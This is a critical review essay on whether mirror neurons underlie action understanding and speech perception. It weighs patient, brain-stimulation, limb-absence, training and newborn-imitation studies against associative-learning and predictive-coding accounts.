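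These abilities are hard to test separately, because an observer who misreads the movement will often get the intention wrong too. Poorly matched tasks make this harder. In 2005 Marco Iacoboni and colleagues found that part of the right inferior frontal cortex responded more to actions in a setting that gave clues to the person's intention than to the same actions without a setting. But Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, point out that the two sets of scenes contained different numbers of objects. Seeing an object can itself activate motor areas, so the extra response may have had nothing to do with intentions.

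### Patients who cannot perform actions

Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia relied partly on evidence from patients with brain damage. Some people with damage to motor circuits can no longer recognise familiar actions in pictures or videos, which they called "a compelling argument for the crucial role of mirror neurons". Urgesi, Candidi and Avenanti (2014), in *Neuroanatomical substrates of action perception and understanding*, combined 11 studies covering 361 patients and found three regions where damage tended to go with poor perception or understanding of actions: one each in the inferior frontal cortex, the inferior parietal cortex and the temporal lobe.

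The association can be specific to a body part. In one study, patients who had difficulty performing hand actions also had difficulty identifying the sounds of hand actions, while those who had trouble moving their lips had trouble with the sounds of mouth actions. General confusion or poor attention would not produce this pattern. But a stroke could damage separate, nearby circuits for performing and recognising a body part's actions, so the two deficits would occur together even if neither ability depended on the other.

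Patients who have only one of the deficits are therefore more informative. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, list several reports of people who performed actions badly but recognised them normally, including patients whom Negri and colleagues described in 2007. These patients could name pictures, videos or mimes of actions, or match them to words. Another patient, J.R., had a disease that progressively shrank his premotor cortex, primary motor cortex, inferior frontal gyrus and other areas on both sides of the brain. Over three years he became steadily worse at producing actions, yet he still recognised them as accurately and quickly as healthy people did.

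Some of these cases are better tests than others. Patients with apraxia have difficulty performing learned actions, and weakness or loss of feeling does not explain the difficulty. A patient may have an intact motor programme but be unable to carry it out, so the programme could still support recognition. J.R. is a better test because the disease affected the areas that supposedly simulate actions. Someone who thinks recognition needs the motor system could reply that enough of the tissue survived, but would then have to explain why it was enough for normal recognition when it was no longer enough for normal action.

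### Disrupting the premotor cortex

Magnetic stimulation avoids some of these problems because researchers can compare the same person's performance after stimulating different sites. Michael, Sandberg and colleagues (2014), in *Continuous Theta-Burst Stimulation Demonstrates a Causal Role of Premotor Homunculus*, tested 20 people in two sessions each. In one session they applied rapid magnetic pulses for 20 seconds to the part of the left premotor cortex that controls the hand, and in the other to the part that controls the lips. This stimulation makes the tissue less excitable for about 20 minutes.

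The participants then watched half-second videos of mimed hand and mouth actions and did three tasks. In the easiest, they chose the still picture that showed the action in the video. In the next, they chose the object that went with the action, such as a key for a turning movement at a front door. In the hardest, two of the objects fitted the movement but only one also fitted the setting, so if the same movement was made at a workbench, the correct choice was a screwdriver.

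Participants were less accurate with hand actions after stimulation of the hand area than of the lip area, and the reverse was true for mouth actions (p = 0.016 for the interaction). Each site served as a control for the other, so a general effect such as discomfort cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that something in or closely connected to the premotor cortex contributes to performance on these tasks.

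Researchers disagree about which ability the premotor cortex contributes to. In *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, Catmur (2014) noted that all three tasks required people to perceive the action, and that the effect of stimulation did not differ significantly between tasks. If the premotor cortex helped people identify goals as well as perceive actions, she argued, stimulation should have impaired performance more in the two harder tasks. Michael, Sandberg and colleagues (2014), in *Unconvincing statistical and functional inferences*, replied that the lack of a significant difference does not show that the effects were equal, especially with so few participants. They also argued that information about movements can contribute to judgments about goals.

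Both replies seem right, but they show only that the experiment is consistent with the premotor cortex contributing to the recognition of goals. The result would have been the same if the premotor cortex contributed only to perceiving movements.

Thompson and colleagues designed their 2022 experiments to separate recognising an action from recognising the intention behind it. They showed 36 people a phrase followed by a picture of a mimed hand action, and asked whether the two matched. The phrase described either the action ("to turn") or what they called the intention ("to open"). Both conditions used the same pictures, and the researchers matched the phrases for length, frequency and abstractness. As a control, participants did a similar task with household appliances. During each trial the researchers sent two magnetic pulses to either the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes the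 supposed counterpart of F5, or the top of the head.

People took an average of 885 ms to respond to the hand pictures with frontal stimulation, compared with 788 ms when the pulses went to the top of the head. The difference for appliances was only 39 ms and was not significant. Frontal stimulation slowed responses to the hand pictures by about the same amount whether people were judging actions or intentions. People it slowed more on actions also tended to be slower on intentions, and the effect on intentions was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the effect on actions.

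We would expect this if the frontal area helps to identify the action and some other part of the brain then works out the intention. The evidence for the second step is weaker. By the researchers' own measure, there was only "anecdotal" evidence that no separate effect on intentions remained. The phrase "to open" also arguably describes an immediate goal, so the experiment may have tested how people recognise goals more than how they infer hidden mental states.

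In a second experiment, Thompson and colleagues scanned 37 people doing the same tasks. They first located 21 regions that were active during both acting and watching. Nine of these responded more when people identified hand actions than when they identified what appliances do, but none responded more to intentions than to actions. Extra activity for intentions appeared in areas linked through other tasks to thinking about people's mental states. Concluding that those areas identify the intention would again mean inferring function from activation, since the experiment did not disrupt them.

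Some earlier stimulation results suggest a larger role for the motor system. Urgesi and colleagues review experiments in which disrupting the inferior frontal cortex made people worse at matching the goals of actions, and at judging whether someone lifting an object was trying to mislead them about its weight. Poorer perception of the movement could explain the second deficit, even though the task seems to test whether people can identify intentions, because the clue to the deception presumably lies in how the person moves. This explanation fits less well with an experiment in which stimulating frontal and parietal areas, but not temporal ones, affected people's representation of goals regardless of the body part used. If the problem were only poorer perception of the movement, one would expect stimulating the temporal areas that process moving bodies to cause it too.

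A weakness of all these experiments is that a pulse to one area can affect others that it connects to. The motor cortex connects with visual areas that help us control our own movements, so stimulating motor areas could impair recognition by disturbing vision. Catmur suggested combining stimulation with brain imaging to check for this.

### People who never had the motor programme

If observers recognise a hand movement by matching it to the motor command they would use to make it, someone who has never had arms should be at a serious disadvantage. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) tested five people born without upper limbs in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*. They have since added three more and compared all eight with 27 people with typical limbs.

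In the first task, an actress mimed 20 familiar actions, such as playing the guitar. Participants watched each action in 14 clips of increasing length, starting at a third of a second, and the researchers recorded how many clips they needed to recognise it. The people born without arms needed slightly fewer than the controls (a median of 4.3 against 4.7). The data were about six times more likely if the people born without arms were at least as good as the controls than if they were worse.

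In the second task, participants saw only 12 moving dots, placed at the actor's main joints. The seven people with legs recognised a median of 10 of the 20 arm actions and 18 of the 20 other actions, while the controls recognised 14 and 17. The eighth participant, who also had no legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. When the actor mimed the same arm actions in full view, both groups recognised nearly all of them.

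In 2016, two of the five participants did relatively well with dots, and the researchers concluded that vision was enough even for displays with very little detail. They changed their minds after testing more participants, and now propose that motor simulation helps when ordinary visual recognition fails. Someone who cannot immediately make sense of a movement might covertly imitate it, which would keep it in memory longer and might reveal its purpose. People with a certain reading disorder do something similar when they identify a letter by tracing its shape.

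Evidence from people with paralysed legs fits this proposal. According to *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* (2018), they recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as other people did, even though earlier studies had found them worse at perceiving human movement from moving dots.

There are two reasons for caution about the limb studies. First, one of the eight participants had working hands close to the shoulders, and three others had some fingers, so these four presumably had motor programmes for parts of the actions. This can't explain the whole result, since the participants with no arms at all recognised every arm action the actor mimed in the final task. Second, people who grow up without arms may develop unusually good visual recognition to compensate. Vannuscorps and Caramazza consider this unlikely, partly because patients like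 J.R. who lost motor abilities as adults also recognise actions normally.

A better reply in defence of mirror neurons is that people born without arms show activity in motor areas for the mouth and legs when they watch hand actions. If mirror neurons represent goals, these observers might match someone's grasp with the hand to their own grasp with the foot. Vannuscorps and Caramazza argue that this activity comes after recognition, because the brain must recognise a grasp before it can select a foot movement with the same purpose. Their argument is plausible and essentially the same as Csibra's about monkeys, but these experiments do not test it.

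Slower judgements about awkward hand positions are not a reliable sign of motor simulation. When people judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand, they take longer if the hand is in a position that would be awkward to adopt, and researchers had taken this as evidence that people mentally move their own hands. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* (2012) reports the same pattern in one of the earlier cases, a man born without upper limbs, who was as fast and accurate as other people.

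Facial expressions allow a similar test. People with Moebius syndrome are born with facial paralysis that is usually complete and on both sides. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, gave 11 of them and 25 controls five difficult tests of recognising expressions. To count as normal, a participant had to score no lower than 0.85 standard deviations below the control average on every test, and recognise expressions no worse than faces or emotional voices. Two of the 11 met both criteria. These two could make only slight movements of the mouth and eyelids, and they tended to confuse the same expressions as the controls.

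Two of the 11 participants with Moebius syndrome passed all five tests, which was a strict standard. About 20% of people with typical faces would fall below the threshold on any one test. If scores on the five tests were independent, only about a third of people with typical faces would pass all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), or three to four in a group of 11. The scores are probably correlated, so more would pass. The other nine participants may have struggled because of their paralysis, but Moebius syndrome also often affects vision, and this study cannot separate the two explanations. The two who passed still show that a person can recognise expressions efficiently without being able to simulate them.

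### Where the brain represents "opening"

If the premotor cortex identifies the goals of actions, its activity should have something in common when a person watches different movements with the same goal. Moritz Wurm and Angelika Lingnau tested this in 2015 by training classifiers on fMRI patterns from people watching someone open or close bottles and boxes. The easiest task was to distinguish opening from closing one particular bottle. A harder task was to generalise to a bottle with a different kind of closure, and the hardest was to generalise from bottles to boxes.

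Patterns in the premotor cortex distinguished the actions only at the most concrete level. Patterns in the inferior parietal cortex and the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a largely visual region towards the back and side of the brain, still distinguished them when the objects and movements changed. Vannuscorps and Caramazza say that imaging studies of familiar actions generally point to these two regions rather than to motor areas.

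This makes it less likely that people identify goals in the premotor cortex. But fMRI can miss a code whose cells are finely intermixed, and decoding "opening" from a region does not show that the brain uses that region to recognise opening. An abstract code in the inferior parietal lobule also does not favour a purely visual account over one that gives mirror neurons a role. Fogassi and colleagues recorded mirror neurons there in monkeys, and Thompson and colleagues found that it was among the regions active during both acting and watching.

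### Low-level help or understanding from the inside

In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed the pattern-analysis, patient and stimulation studies. They concluded that brain areas with mirror neurons contribute to low-level processing of observed actions, such as distinguishing types of grip, but not to high-level interpretation, such as inferring the person's intentions.

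Stimulation experiments give reasonable support to the positive half of this verdict, if "contribute" doesn't mean "are necessary". In the 2022 experiment, people with a disrupted frontal area still answered correctly on most trials. The negative half is plausible but has less evidence. Few experiments have tested goals or intentions while controlling for perception of the movement, and the frontal and parietal stimulation result on goals is evidence against it. A few researchers also did much of the work. Catmur wrote the 2014 objection and co-wrote both papers with Thompson and Bird, while Vannuscorps and Caramazza were involved in most of the research on missing limbs and facial paralysis.

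David Kemmerer, in *Reflections on Gregory Hickok's The myth of mirror neurons*, agrees with Hickok that mirror neurons are not the basis of action understanding, but argues that motor regions still play a significant part in perceiving and interpreting actions. Bougou and colleagues still describe the shared parietal code as supporting action understanding, although they recorded activity without disrupting it.

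Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia can accept nearly all of the results from people without arms, because their claim is about understanding "from the inside", not ordinary recognition. But this position fits poorly with their use of patients who fail at ordinary recognition after motor damage as evidence for the theory. Those failures support the theory only if it covers ordinary recognition, and in that case normal recognition after motor damage should count against it.

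In their view, a woman born without arms who correctly reports that someone is playing the guitar still lacks something other observers have. So far the clearest measured difference is that people like her recognise fewer arm actions when these are shown as a dozen moving dots. This deficit in identifying movements under difficult conditions is far from enough to show that she understands guitar playing less deeply than other people who have never held a guitar.

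## Training that reverses mirror responses

Researchers can also intervene on the motor system by retraining it. If seeing a movement prepares your muscles to make it only because you have usually seen and made that movement together, practising a different pairing should change the response. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) tested this in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, using sideways movements of the index and little fingers.

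### The counter-mirror experiment

Participants watched a hand on a screen move either its index finger or its little finger. During the movement, a magnetic pulse over the left motor cortex made two muscles in the participant's right hand twitch, one that moves each finger. Before any training, each muscle twitched more strongly when the participant saw the movement that muscle produces. Measuring two muscles matters because a larger twitch in one could simply mean that the person was more alert, or that the coil sat closer to the part of the brain that controls that muscle.

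The researchers first tested 44 people, then kept the 16 who showed the clearest effect and divided them randomly into two groups. Over 864 trials, one group moved the same finger as the hand on the screen. The other group received "counter-mirror" training, in which they moved the little finger when they saw the index finger move, and vice versa. This task was harder, and the counter-mirror group took 450 ms to respond on average, compared with 275 ms in the matching group, though they became faster with practice.

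A day later, the pattern in the counter-mirror group had reversed (p = 0.001 for the change). The sight of an index finger moving now favoured the little-finger muscle. The matching group showed no change (p = 0.794). Both groups had seen and made each movement equally often, and only the pairing differed, so neither watching nor moving alone can explain the reversal.

Selecting people with unusually clear effects would make the effect shrink on a second test, because some of them scored high by chance. But it would shrink in both groups, and only towards the average of all 44 people, which was still a mirror response. The small size of the groups, eight people each, is a greater concern. Cavallo, Heyes and colleagues later gave counter-mirror training to 18 new people and again found that it changed the muscle responses (*Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial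 magnetic stimulation*, 2013).

The change also appears in brain scans. *Learning to understand others' actions* (Press, Heyes and Kilner, 2010) describes an fMRI experiment in which people were trained to lift a foot when they saw a hand lift, and a hand when they saw a foot lift. Parts of their premotor and parietal cortex responded more to the sight of feet than hands, whereas the same areas responded more to hands in a group trained to make matching movements.

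### How learning could make a mirror neuron

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes had predicted this flexibility. On her associative account, mirror neurons begin as ordinary motor neurons and acquire their visual responses through the same kind of learning that makes a dog salivate at a bell. Cook and colleagues, a group that includes Heyes, set out the process roughly as follows:

1. At first, visual cells that respond to the sight of actions have only weak and unsystematic connections to the motor cells that produce them.
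2. An infant opens its hand while looking at it. The visual cell for an opening hand and the motor cell for opening the hand fire at about the same time.
3. Each repetition strengthens the connection between the two cells.
4. Later, the infant sees someone else's hand open. The visual cell fires and now activates the motor cell too, which has become a mirror neuron.

Infants cannot watch their own faces, so they need mirrors or other people to see a facial movement while making it. In face-to-face play, adults imitate infants about once a minute. Later in life, people often see a movement while making it in sport and dance. Sound can also link seeing a movement with making it, because lip-smacking makes the same noise whoever does it.

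It is not enough for the two cells to fire together. One event must also predict the other, which psychologists call contingency. A simple measure is:

contingency = P(see the action | perform it) − P(see the action | do not perform it)

In a made-up example, an infant sees an opening hand 60% of the times it opens its own and 10% of the times it doesn't. The contingency is the difference between these rates, 0.5, so the connection between seeing and doing should strengthen. If someone nearby opens and closes their hand so often that the second rate also rises to 60%, seeing and doing coincide just as often as before, but the contingency is zero and the infant should learn little or nothing.

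Associative learning explains the variety of mirror neurons well. A monkey that watches itself use a precision grip should develop strictly congruent cells. A monkey that feeds in a group sees many kinds of grasp while grasping, so it should develop broadly congruent cells. A monkey that regularly sees someone put food down and then takes it should also develop logically related cells.

Learning might also explain the parietal cells that seemed to encode intentions. In one experiment, rats learned that a tone meant a shock in a coconut-scented chamber and food in an aniseed-scented one. When they returned to the coconut chamber, they froze at the tone again. Cook and colleagues suggest that the container in the study by Fogassi and colleagues, like the scent, determined which learned association the sight of a grasp would activate, without the cells representing what the experimenter wanted.

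If the associative account is right, shared activation is weaker evidence of shared function, because ordinary learning would produce it either way.

### The case for an evolved adaptation

The rival account holds that some common ancestors of monkeys and humans had a stronger genetic tendency to develop mirror neurons, and that this tendency spread because those individuals understood others better and left more offspring. Experience still has a role. Gallese and other colleagues suggested in 2009 that connections form before birth between motor areas and areas that will later process vision, and that seeing and moving help these connections mature. The two accounts disagree about whether genes or the infant's experience of seeing and moving determines which sight is linked to which movement.

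The argument from design is that mirror neurons seem too well suited to representing goals to be an accident. Cook and colleagues reply that many of them are sensitive to details that a goal detector should ignore. In the 1996 recordings, 37.5% responded differently to the experimenter's left and right hands, and 64% responded more to one direction of movement. Monkeys that had seen people use tools also developed cells that responded to grasping with pliers, which no ancestral monkey could have encountered, and many of these cells responded more to the tool than to a hand.

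These results rule out a fixed, inherited list of matched actions, but natural selection could still have produced a form of learning specialized for actions. Michael Arbib and colleagues proposed something like this. However, mirror responses also seem to attach to things that are not actions. Press, Gillmeister and Heyes (2007), in *Sensorimotor experience enhances automatic imitation of robotic action*, studied automatic imitation, the tendency to make a movement faster when you see it than when you see a different one. At first, a robotic pincer produced less automatic imitation than a human hand did. After people had opened and closed their hands along with the pincer for about 50 minutes, the two effects were equally strong. Press, Catmur and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes*, paired hand actions with shapes. A learning process reserved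 for actions should not extend so easily to pincers and shapes, though nobody has said precisely what limits such a process would have.

Retraining adults is weaker evidence about the origin of mirror responses than it may appear. Cook and colleagues argue that, on some evolutionary theories, an adaptation for understanding should resist experiences that interfere with it. But people could inherit the original connections and still be able to change them, and the 2007 experiment would then have had the same result.

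### Newborn imitation

Newborns offer a better test because they have had little opportunity to learn. If a baby who has never seen its own tongue sticks it out after seeing an adult do so, something other than visual experience of its own movements must link seeing the action to performing it. Defenders of the adaptation account rely on reports, beginning with a 1977 paper by Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore, that very young infants imitate adults.

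Many attempts to repeat these findings failed. In a 2011 review that Cook and colleagues draw on, positive reports clearly outnumbered negative ones for only one gesture, sticking out the tongue. The true record is probably worse, since negative results are harder to publish. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and lively music, and do so more for a mechanical tongue or a disembodied mouth. The behavior looks more like a general reaction to something exciting than imitation.

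The evidence from monkeys is similarly fragile. One study reported that infant macaques copied tongue movements and lip smacking at three days old, but not at one, seven or fourteen days. A later study found that infants in their first week smacked their lips more while watching someone do it than while watching a still face. However, this was because they smacked their lips less than usual while watching the still face, not because they did it more than usual while watching lip smacking.

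Cook and colleagues also cite a study of two-year-old twins in which differences in imitation came mostly from the environment. But the environment could cause most of these differences even if genes are the reason that people can imitate at all. Similarly, genes are the reason that people usually have ten fingers, even though most differences in the number come from accidents.

The studies of newborns therefore give little support to the adaptation account, but they don't refute it, because many inherited traits appear only later in development. Clear imitation at a few weeks of age wouldn't refute the associative account either. Infants can learn within a few trials what their actions cause, so the associative account predicts that mirror responses will appear early.

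### Does training replace the old response?

Defenders of mirror neurons as the basis of action understanding have objected to the training studies. Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia pointed out that the finger movements had no object, while mirror neurons code actions directed at objects. Cook and colleagues replied that experience also changes pianists' responses to actions on objects, and that in one monkey study 73% of the mirror responses to grasping also occurred for mimed grasps. The objection that muscle twitches and brain scans measure mirror neurons only indirectly is harder to answer. Several methods give consistent results, but by 2014 nobody had systematically tested how such training affects single mirror neurons in monkeys.

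The most serious objection is that training may leave the original response intact and add a slower one that overrides it. In *Early and late motor responses to action observation*, Barchiesi and Cattaneo (2013) found that training affected motor responses 320 ms after an observed movement but not at 250 ms. They concluded that automatic mirror responses and newly learned associations come from separate mechanisms. Cook and colleagues suspected that the task measured responses to direction in space rather than to the action itself. However, Barchiesi and Cattaneo had run a control experiment with rotating objects and concluded that spatial effects were not enough to explain their results.

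The experiment by Cavallo and colleagues was partly a response to this. They found that mirror responses first appeared about 200 ms after the movement, and that counter-mirror training changed them at 200, 250 and 320 ms. If the training had added only a slow response, it should not have changed the responses at 200 ms.

The newest evidence conflicts with the earlier studies. Genovese, Fanghella and colleagues (2026), in *Does experience modulate automatic imitation?*, tested 80 people, far more than the earlier studies did. Participants bent or straightened their fingers according to a coloured cue while a hand on the screen did one or the other. The researchers measured automatic imitation as the extra time participants took when the two movements differed. When the cue came 200 ms after the hand moved, counter-mirror training cut this extra time from 47 to 23 ms. When the cue and the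 movement came together, the extra time barely changed (23 ms before training and 21 ms after), and the data were 3.7 times more likely if training had no effect at that point than if it had reduced the extra time.

Genovese and colleagues favour an explanation with two routes, a fast one that training does not change and a slower one that training creates. But even with no delay, participants took about 350 to 400 ms to respond, so a change in the motor system at 200 ms should have had time to influence their responses. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless twitches and reaction times measure different things. It may also matter that Heyes and Catmur co-wrote the paper with Cavallo, while Barchiesi and Sinigaglia co-wrote the one with Genovese, so each side has found what its theory predicts. Training clearly changes the response to observed movements, but if it does so by adding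 a second route, the reversal is weak evidence about where the first one came from.

### From origin to function

In 2009, Hickok used the training studies to argue against the theory of action understanding. If mirror responses help us recognise movements, he reasoned, people whose responses have reversed should mistake one finger for the other, and "presumably" they did not. Press and colleagues replied in a 2010 paper that nobody had checked. Hickok was surely right that people could still tell the fingers apart, but a smaller loss of speed or accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

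They also argued more broadly that a learned by-product can contribute to understanding. Writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved an area for it, yet as people learn to read, an area of the visual cortex becomes specialised for written words, and this area is important for reading. Mirror neurons could likewise arise without evolving for any social purpose and then become useful. The best example so far may be copying other people's movements. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* reports strong evidence that brain areas with mirror neurons play a causal role in it.

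Catmur, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Sensorimotor training alters action understanding*, ran a kind of test that had been missing, in which people judged the weight of boxes by watching someone else lift them. During training, participants lifted heavy boxes while watching someone lift light ones, and vice versa. Compared with a control group, they became worse at judging weight but not at judging duration.

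This links learned associations to judgement, which counts against Hickok's presumption. The researchers conclude that the ability to understand others' actions "results from sensorimotor learning", but showing that training can make a judgement worse does not show that the ability came from such training. Observers can also judge weight from the speed and effort of a lift, so the finding concerns the details of a movement more than the intention behind it. And people may have learned to associate the sight of a light lift with the feeling of a heavy one, without simulating the lift.

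### Predictive coding

James Kilner, Karl Friston and Chris Frith proposed how learned mirror neurons could help an observer infer intentions. A movement alone often does not reveal the intention behind it, because a person who raises a hand in the street may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. In their predictive-coding account, the brain represents an action at several levels, including the intention, the immediate goal and the movement. The context suggests an intention, from which the observer's motor system predicts a goal and then a movement. The brain compares this prediction with what the observer sees and sends any error back up the levels to revise the goal and the intention. It settles on the explanation that leaves the least error.

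In a simplified version with invented numbers, a taxi is approaching, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the person is hailing it rather than swatting a wasp. The hand then makes a quick flick, which is three times as likely from someone swatting. The odds of hailing fall to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the movement were equally likely under both intentions, the odds would stay at 9 to 1, based on the context alone.

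Predictive coding is compatible with the associative account, because the observer could learn from experience which movements go with which goals. It is also a middle position between Csibra's account and direct matching, since it starts from context, as Csibra's does, but still allows the motor system to correct the first guess about an intention. The hidden-grasp cells are consistent with predictive coding, since the motor system could have predicted the part of the action that the monkey did not see. But the associative account explains them too. The start of a reach has usually preceded a grasp, so seeing it could activate the visual representation of grasping and, through that, the motor cell.

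The account explains how mirror neurons could contribute to reading intentions, but does not show that they do. Kilner himself wrote in *More than one pathway to action understanding* (2011) that there was little evidence that mirror neurons enable people to infer intentions.

Cook and colleagues suggested a more direct test in rodents. If learning creates mirror neurons, researchers could train some animals to have more of them than others, or to have them for different actions. They could then check whether animals with mirror neurons for two actions are better at telling those actions apart.

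## Speech perception and the origin of language

People hear themselves whenever they speak, so associative learning should link the sound of each syllable to the movements that produce it. We would therefore expect a listener's speech-motor areas to become active whether or not this helps the listener. Mirror neurons nevertheless gave new life to one large claim about language and inspired another:

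- Hearing speech requires the listener's own speech-motor system.
- Language evolved from a system for mirroring grasps, in the ancestor of Broca's area.

The claim that listeners use their motor system to perceive speech and the claim that language evolved from grasping could each be true without the other, though people often conflate them. Two of the small bones in the mammalian middle ear evolved from jaw bones, but hearing doesn't require a jaw. Similarly, language could have evolved from grasping even if listeners today make no use of their motor system. Evidence about how people perceive speech is therefore of little use in deciding whether language evolved from grasping.

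### The motor theory

Alvin Liberman and colleagues set out the motor theory of speech perception in the 1960s, long before anyone had recorded a mirror neuron. They wanted to explain why listeners hear the same consonant at the start of "dee" and "doo". The acoustic patterns of the two consonants are quite different because the mouth is already preparing for the vowel, but the tongue's movement varies much less than the sound. Liberman proposed that listeners perceive the speaker's articulatory gestures, using the system that produces their own.

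Mirror neurons seemed to supply the mechanism the theory lacked. But *The interpretation of mu suppression as an index of mirror neuron activity* notes that language researchers had long considered the theory incorrect, and that some complained its revival did little to solve its old problems.

By 2009 several studies had found that listening to speech activates motor areas, and that the active area tends to be the one that controls the part of the mouth used to make the sound, such as the lips or tongue. This shared activation is unusually specific, but associative learning would produce the same pattern.

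### Stimulating the lip and tongue areas

*The Motor Somatotopy of Speech Perception*, by D'Ausilio, Pulvermüller and colleagues (2009), is the best-known attempt to go beyond recording brain activity. The team included Luciano Fadiga, one of the discoverers of mirror neurons. Ten people heard syllables that began with "b", "p", "d" or "t" and pressed a button to show which consonant they had heard. Speakers make the first two with the lips and the other two with the tongue. The researchers added enough white noise that listeners would get only about three in four right. Just before each consonant, they sent two magnetic pulses to either the lip area or the tongue area of the left motor cortex. The two sites were about 2 cm apart.

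The table gives response times as a percentage of the same people's times without stimulation:

| Stimulated area | "b" and "p" (lips) | "d" and "t" (tongue) |
|---|---|---|
| Lips | 94.8% | 117.3% |
| Tongue | 113.6% | 93.0% |

People in a pilot experiment took about 0.8 seconds to respond, so a 17% slowdown would be roughly 140 ms. The errors followed the same pattern. When the pulses went to the tongue area, listeners mistook lip sounds for tongue sounds more often than the reverse.

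Each site served as a control for the other, as in the stimulation experiment on recognising hand and mouth actions. But the sample was very small (ten people), and the degrees of freedom suggest that the published test treated their 40 averages as if each came from a different person. I would not rely on the exact p-value (below 0.0005).

D'Ausilio and colleagues acknowledged that the pulses might have worked through premotor areas connected to the motor cortex, and they did not think the motor cortex distinguishes speech sounds by itself. They also rejected Liberman's later view that speech has its own specialised system, since the sites they stimulated also control ordinary movements of the lips and tongue.

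### Perception or response bias?

The same results could arise without any change in what people heard. If a pulse to the tongue area only made listeners more inclined to answer "d" or "t", they would respond faster to those sounds and slower to others. They would also mistake other sounds for "d" or "t" more often.

Such a bias would also matter most in noise, which is where these effects mainly appear. Suppose stimulation doubles the odds of answering "ba" over "da". If the odds of correctly identifying a clear "da" are 100 to 1, they fall to 50 to 1, and the listener is still right 98% of the time. If noise has cut the odds to 2 to 1, they become even, and accuracy falls from 67% to 50%. The arithmetic is the same whether stimulation changes what the listener hears or only which button they choose.

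Smalle, Rogers and Möttönen (2014), in *Dissociating Contributions of the Motor Cortex to Speech Perception and Response Bias*, tried to separate the motor cortex's effect on perception from its effect on response bias. They used synthetic syllables that changed from "ba" to "da" in eight steps. These consonants differ mainly at the start. According to *Rapid auditory and phonemic processing relies on the left planum temporale*, a 2024 study, one resonance of the voice sweeps upwards for "b" and downwards for "d" during its first 25 ms. Participants heard pairs of syllables and judged whether they were the same or different, before and after 15 minutes of magnetic pulses that temporarily suppressed either the lip or the hand area of the motor cortex.

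A hit is a "different" response to a pair that differs, and a false alarm is a "different" response to an identical pair. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the two rates give separate measures of sensitivity (d′) and bias (c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. A listener who only becomes more reluctant to answer "different" will have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, while one who hears the difference less well will have fewer hits without that drop in false alarms.

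After stimulation of the lip area, hits fell from 71% to 60%, while false alarms hardly changed (17% and 18%). Smalle and colleagues calculated d′ with a version of the formula suited to same-different judgements and found that it fell from 2.97 to 2.40. After stimulation of the hand area, d′ did not fall, but c dropped from 0.29 to 0.09, so people became less inclined to answer "same".

This is decent, though not overwhelming, evidence that the lip area affects sensitivity. The change in d′ across the three sessions of the lip experiment was only marginally significant (P = 0.06). The direct comparison of before and after was significant, as was the difference between the lip group (18 people) and the hand group (17 people).

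An earlier experiment from the same laboratory helps because it required no answers. Participants watched a silent film while speech sounds played, and the researchers measured the brain's automatic response to a change in the sounds. Suppressing the lip area weakened this response for speech but not for piano tones. The 2026 review *Embodied Speech* takes these experiments as confirming that motor areas contribute to perception itself, but *Bilateral human laryngeal motor cortex in perceptual decision of lexical tone*, a 2023 stimulation study, still listed the stage at which motor areas have their influence as an open question. Smalle and colleagues also acknowledge that the pulses could disturb auditory areas through their connections to the motor cortex.

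### People who understand speech but cannot produce it

Showing that the motor system influences speech perception would not establish Liberman's claim that perception requires it. If he was right, people who lose the ability to speak because of damage to speech-motor areas should also have severe trouble hearing the difference between similar words.

*Effect of Bilateral Opercular Syndrome on Speech Perception* (Walker, Rollo and colleagues, 2021) reports on two women with damage on both sides of the brain, one after surgery for epilepsy and the other after a series of strokes and operations. One woman had not spoken for 9 years and the other for 12. Asked whether two spoken words, such as "might" and "night", were the same, they got 37 and 40 out of 40 right. Both also matched clearly spoken words to pictures almost perfectly.

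The younger woman, whose motor damage was more extensive, did much worse with made-up words (25 out of 40). The made-up words contained the same consonant contrasts as the real words, so she could evidently hear the contrasts. Walker and colleagues attribute her difficulty to short-term memory. To compare two meaningless syllables, a listener has to hold the first in mind, and silently rehearsing it uses the speech-motor system.

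She also failed almost completely on a test with synthetic words in noise. This is weak evidence for a motor contribution, because with naturally spoken words in noise she scored 16 out of 20, just within the range of the four controls (16 to 19). The synthetic test was hard for other reasons, and about one in six healthy students in an earlier study had failed to complete it properly.

These cases are strong evidence against the claim that speech perception requires an intact speech-motor system, but weaker evidence about what that system does in other people. The two women's brains had years to adapt, and both women reported inner speech, so some of the brain systems for planning speech may have survived.

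Studies of larger groups support the same conclusion. In *Are mirror neurons the basis of speech perception?*, Rogalsky, Love and colleagues (2011) studied five people with damage to the frontal and parietal areas that supposedly make up the human mirror system. Those with purely frontal and parietal damage performed at or near ceiling, and problems appeared only when the damage extended to auditory regions of the temporal lobe. In *The Neuroanatomy of Speech Processing* (2022), Rogalsky, Basilakos and colleagues studied 158 people with brain damage. Of the 113 with a left-hemisphere stroke, 95% understood clearly spoken words almost perfectly.

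The 2022 study also found that telling syllables apart and understanding words can fail separately. Damage to the left superior temporal gyrus, an area important for hearing, was associated with poor performance on both syllable discrimination and understanding words in noise. Damage to sensorimotor regions higher up and towards the back was associated only with poor syllable discrimination. Many of the stimulation experiments used syllables, and comparing or labeling isolated syllables may draw on the motor system in ways that ordinary listening does not.

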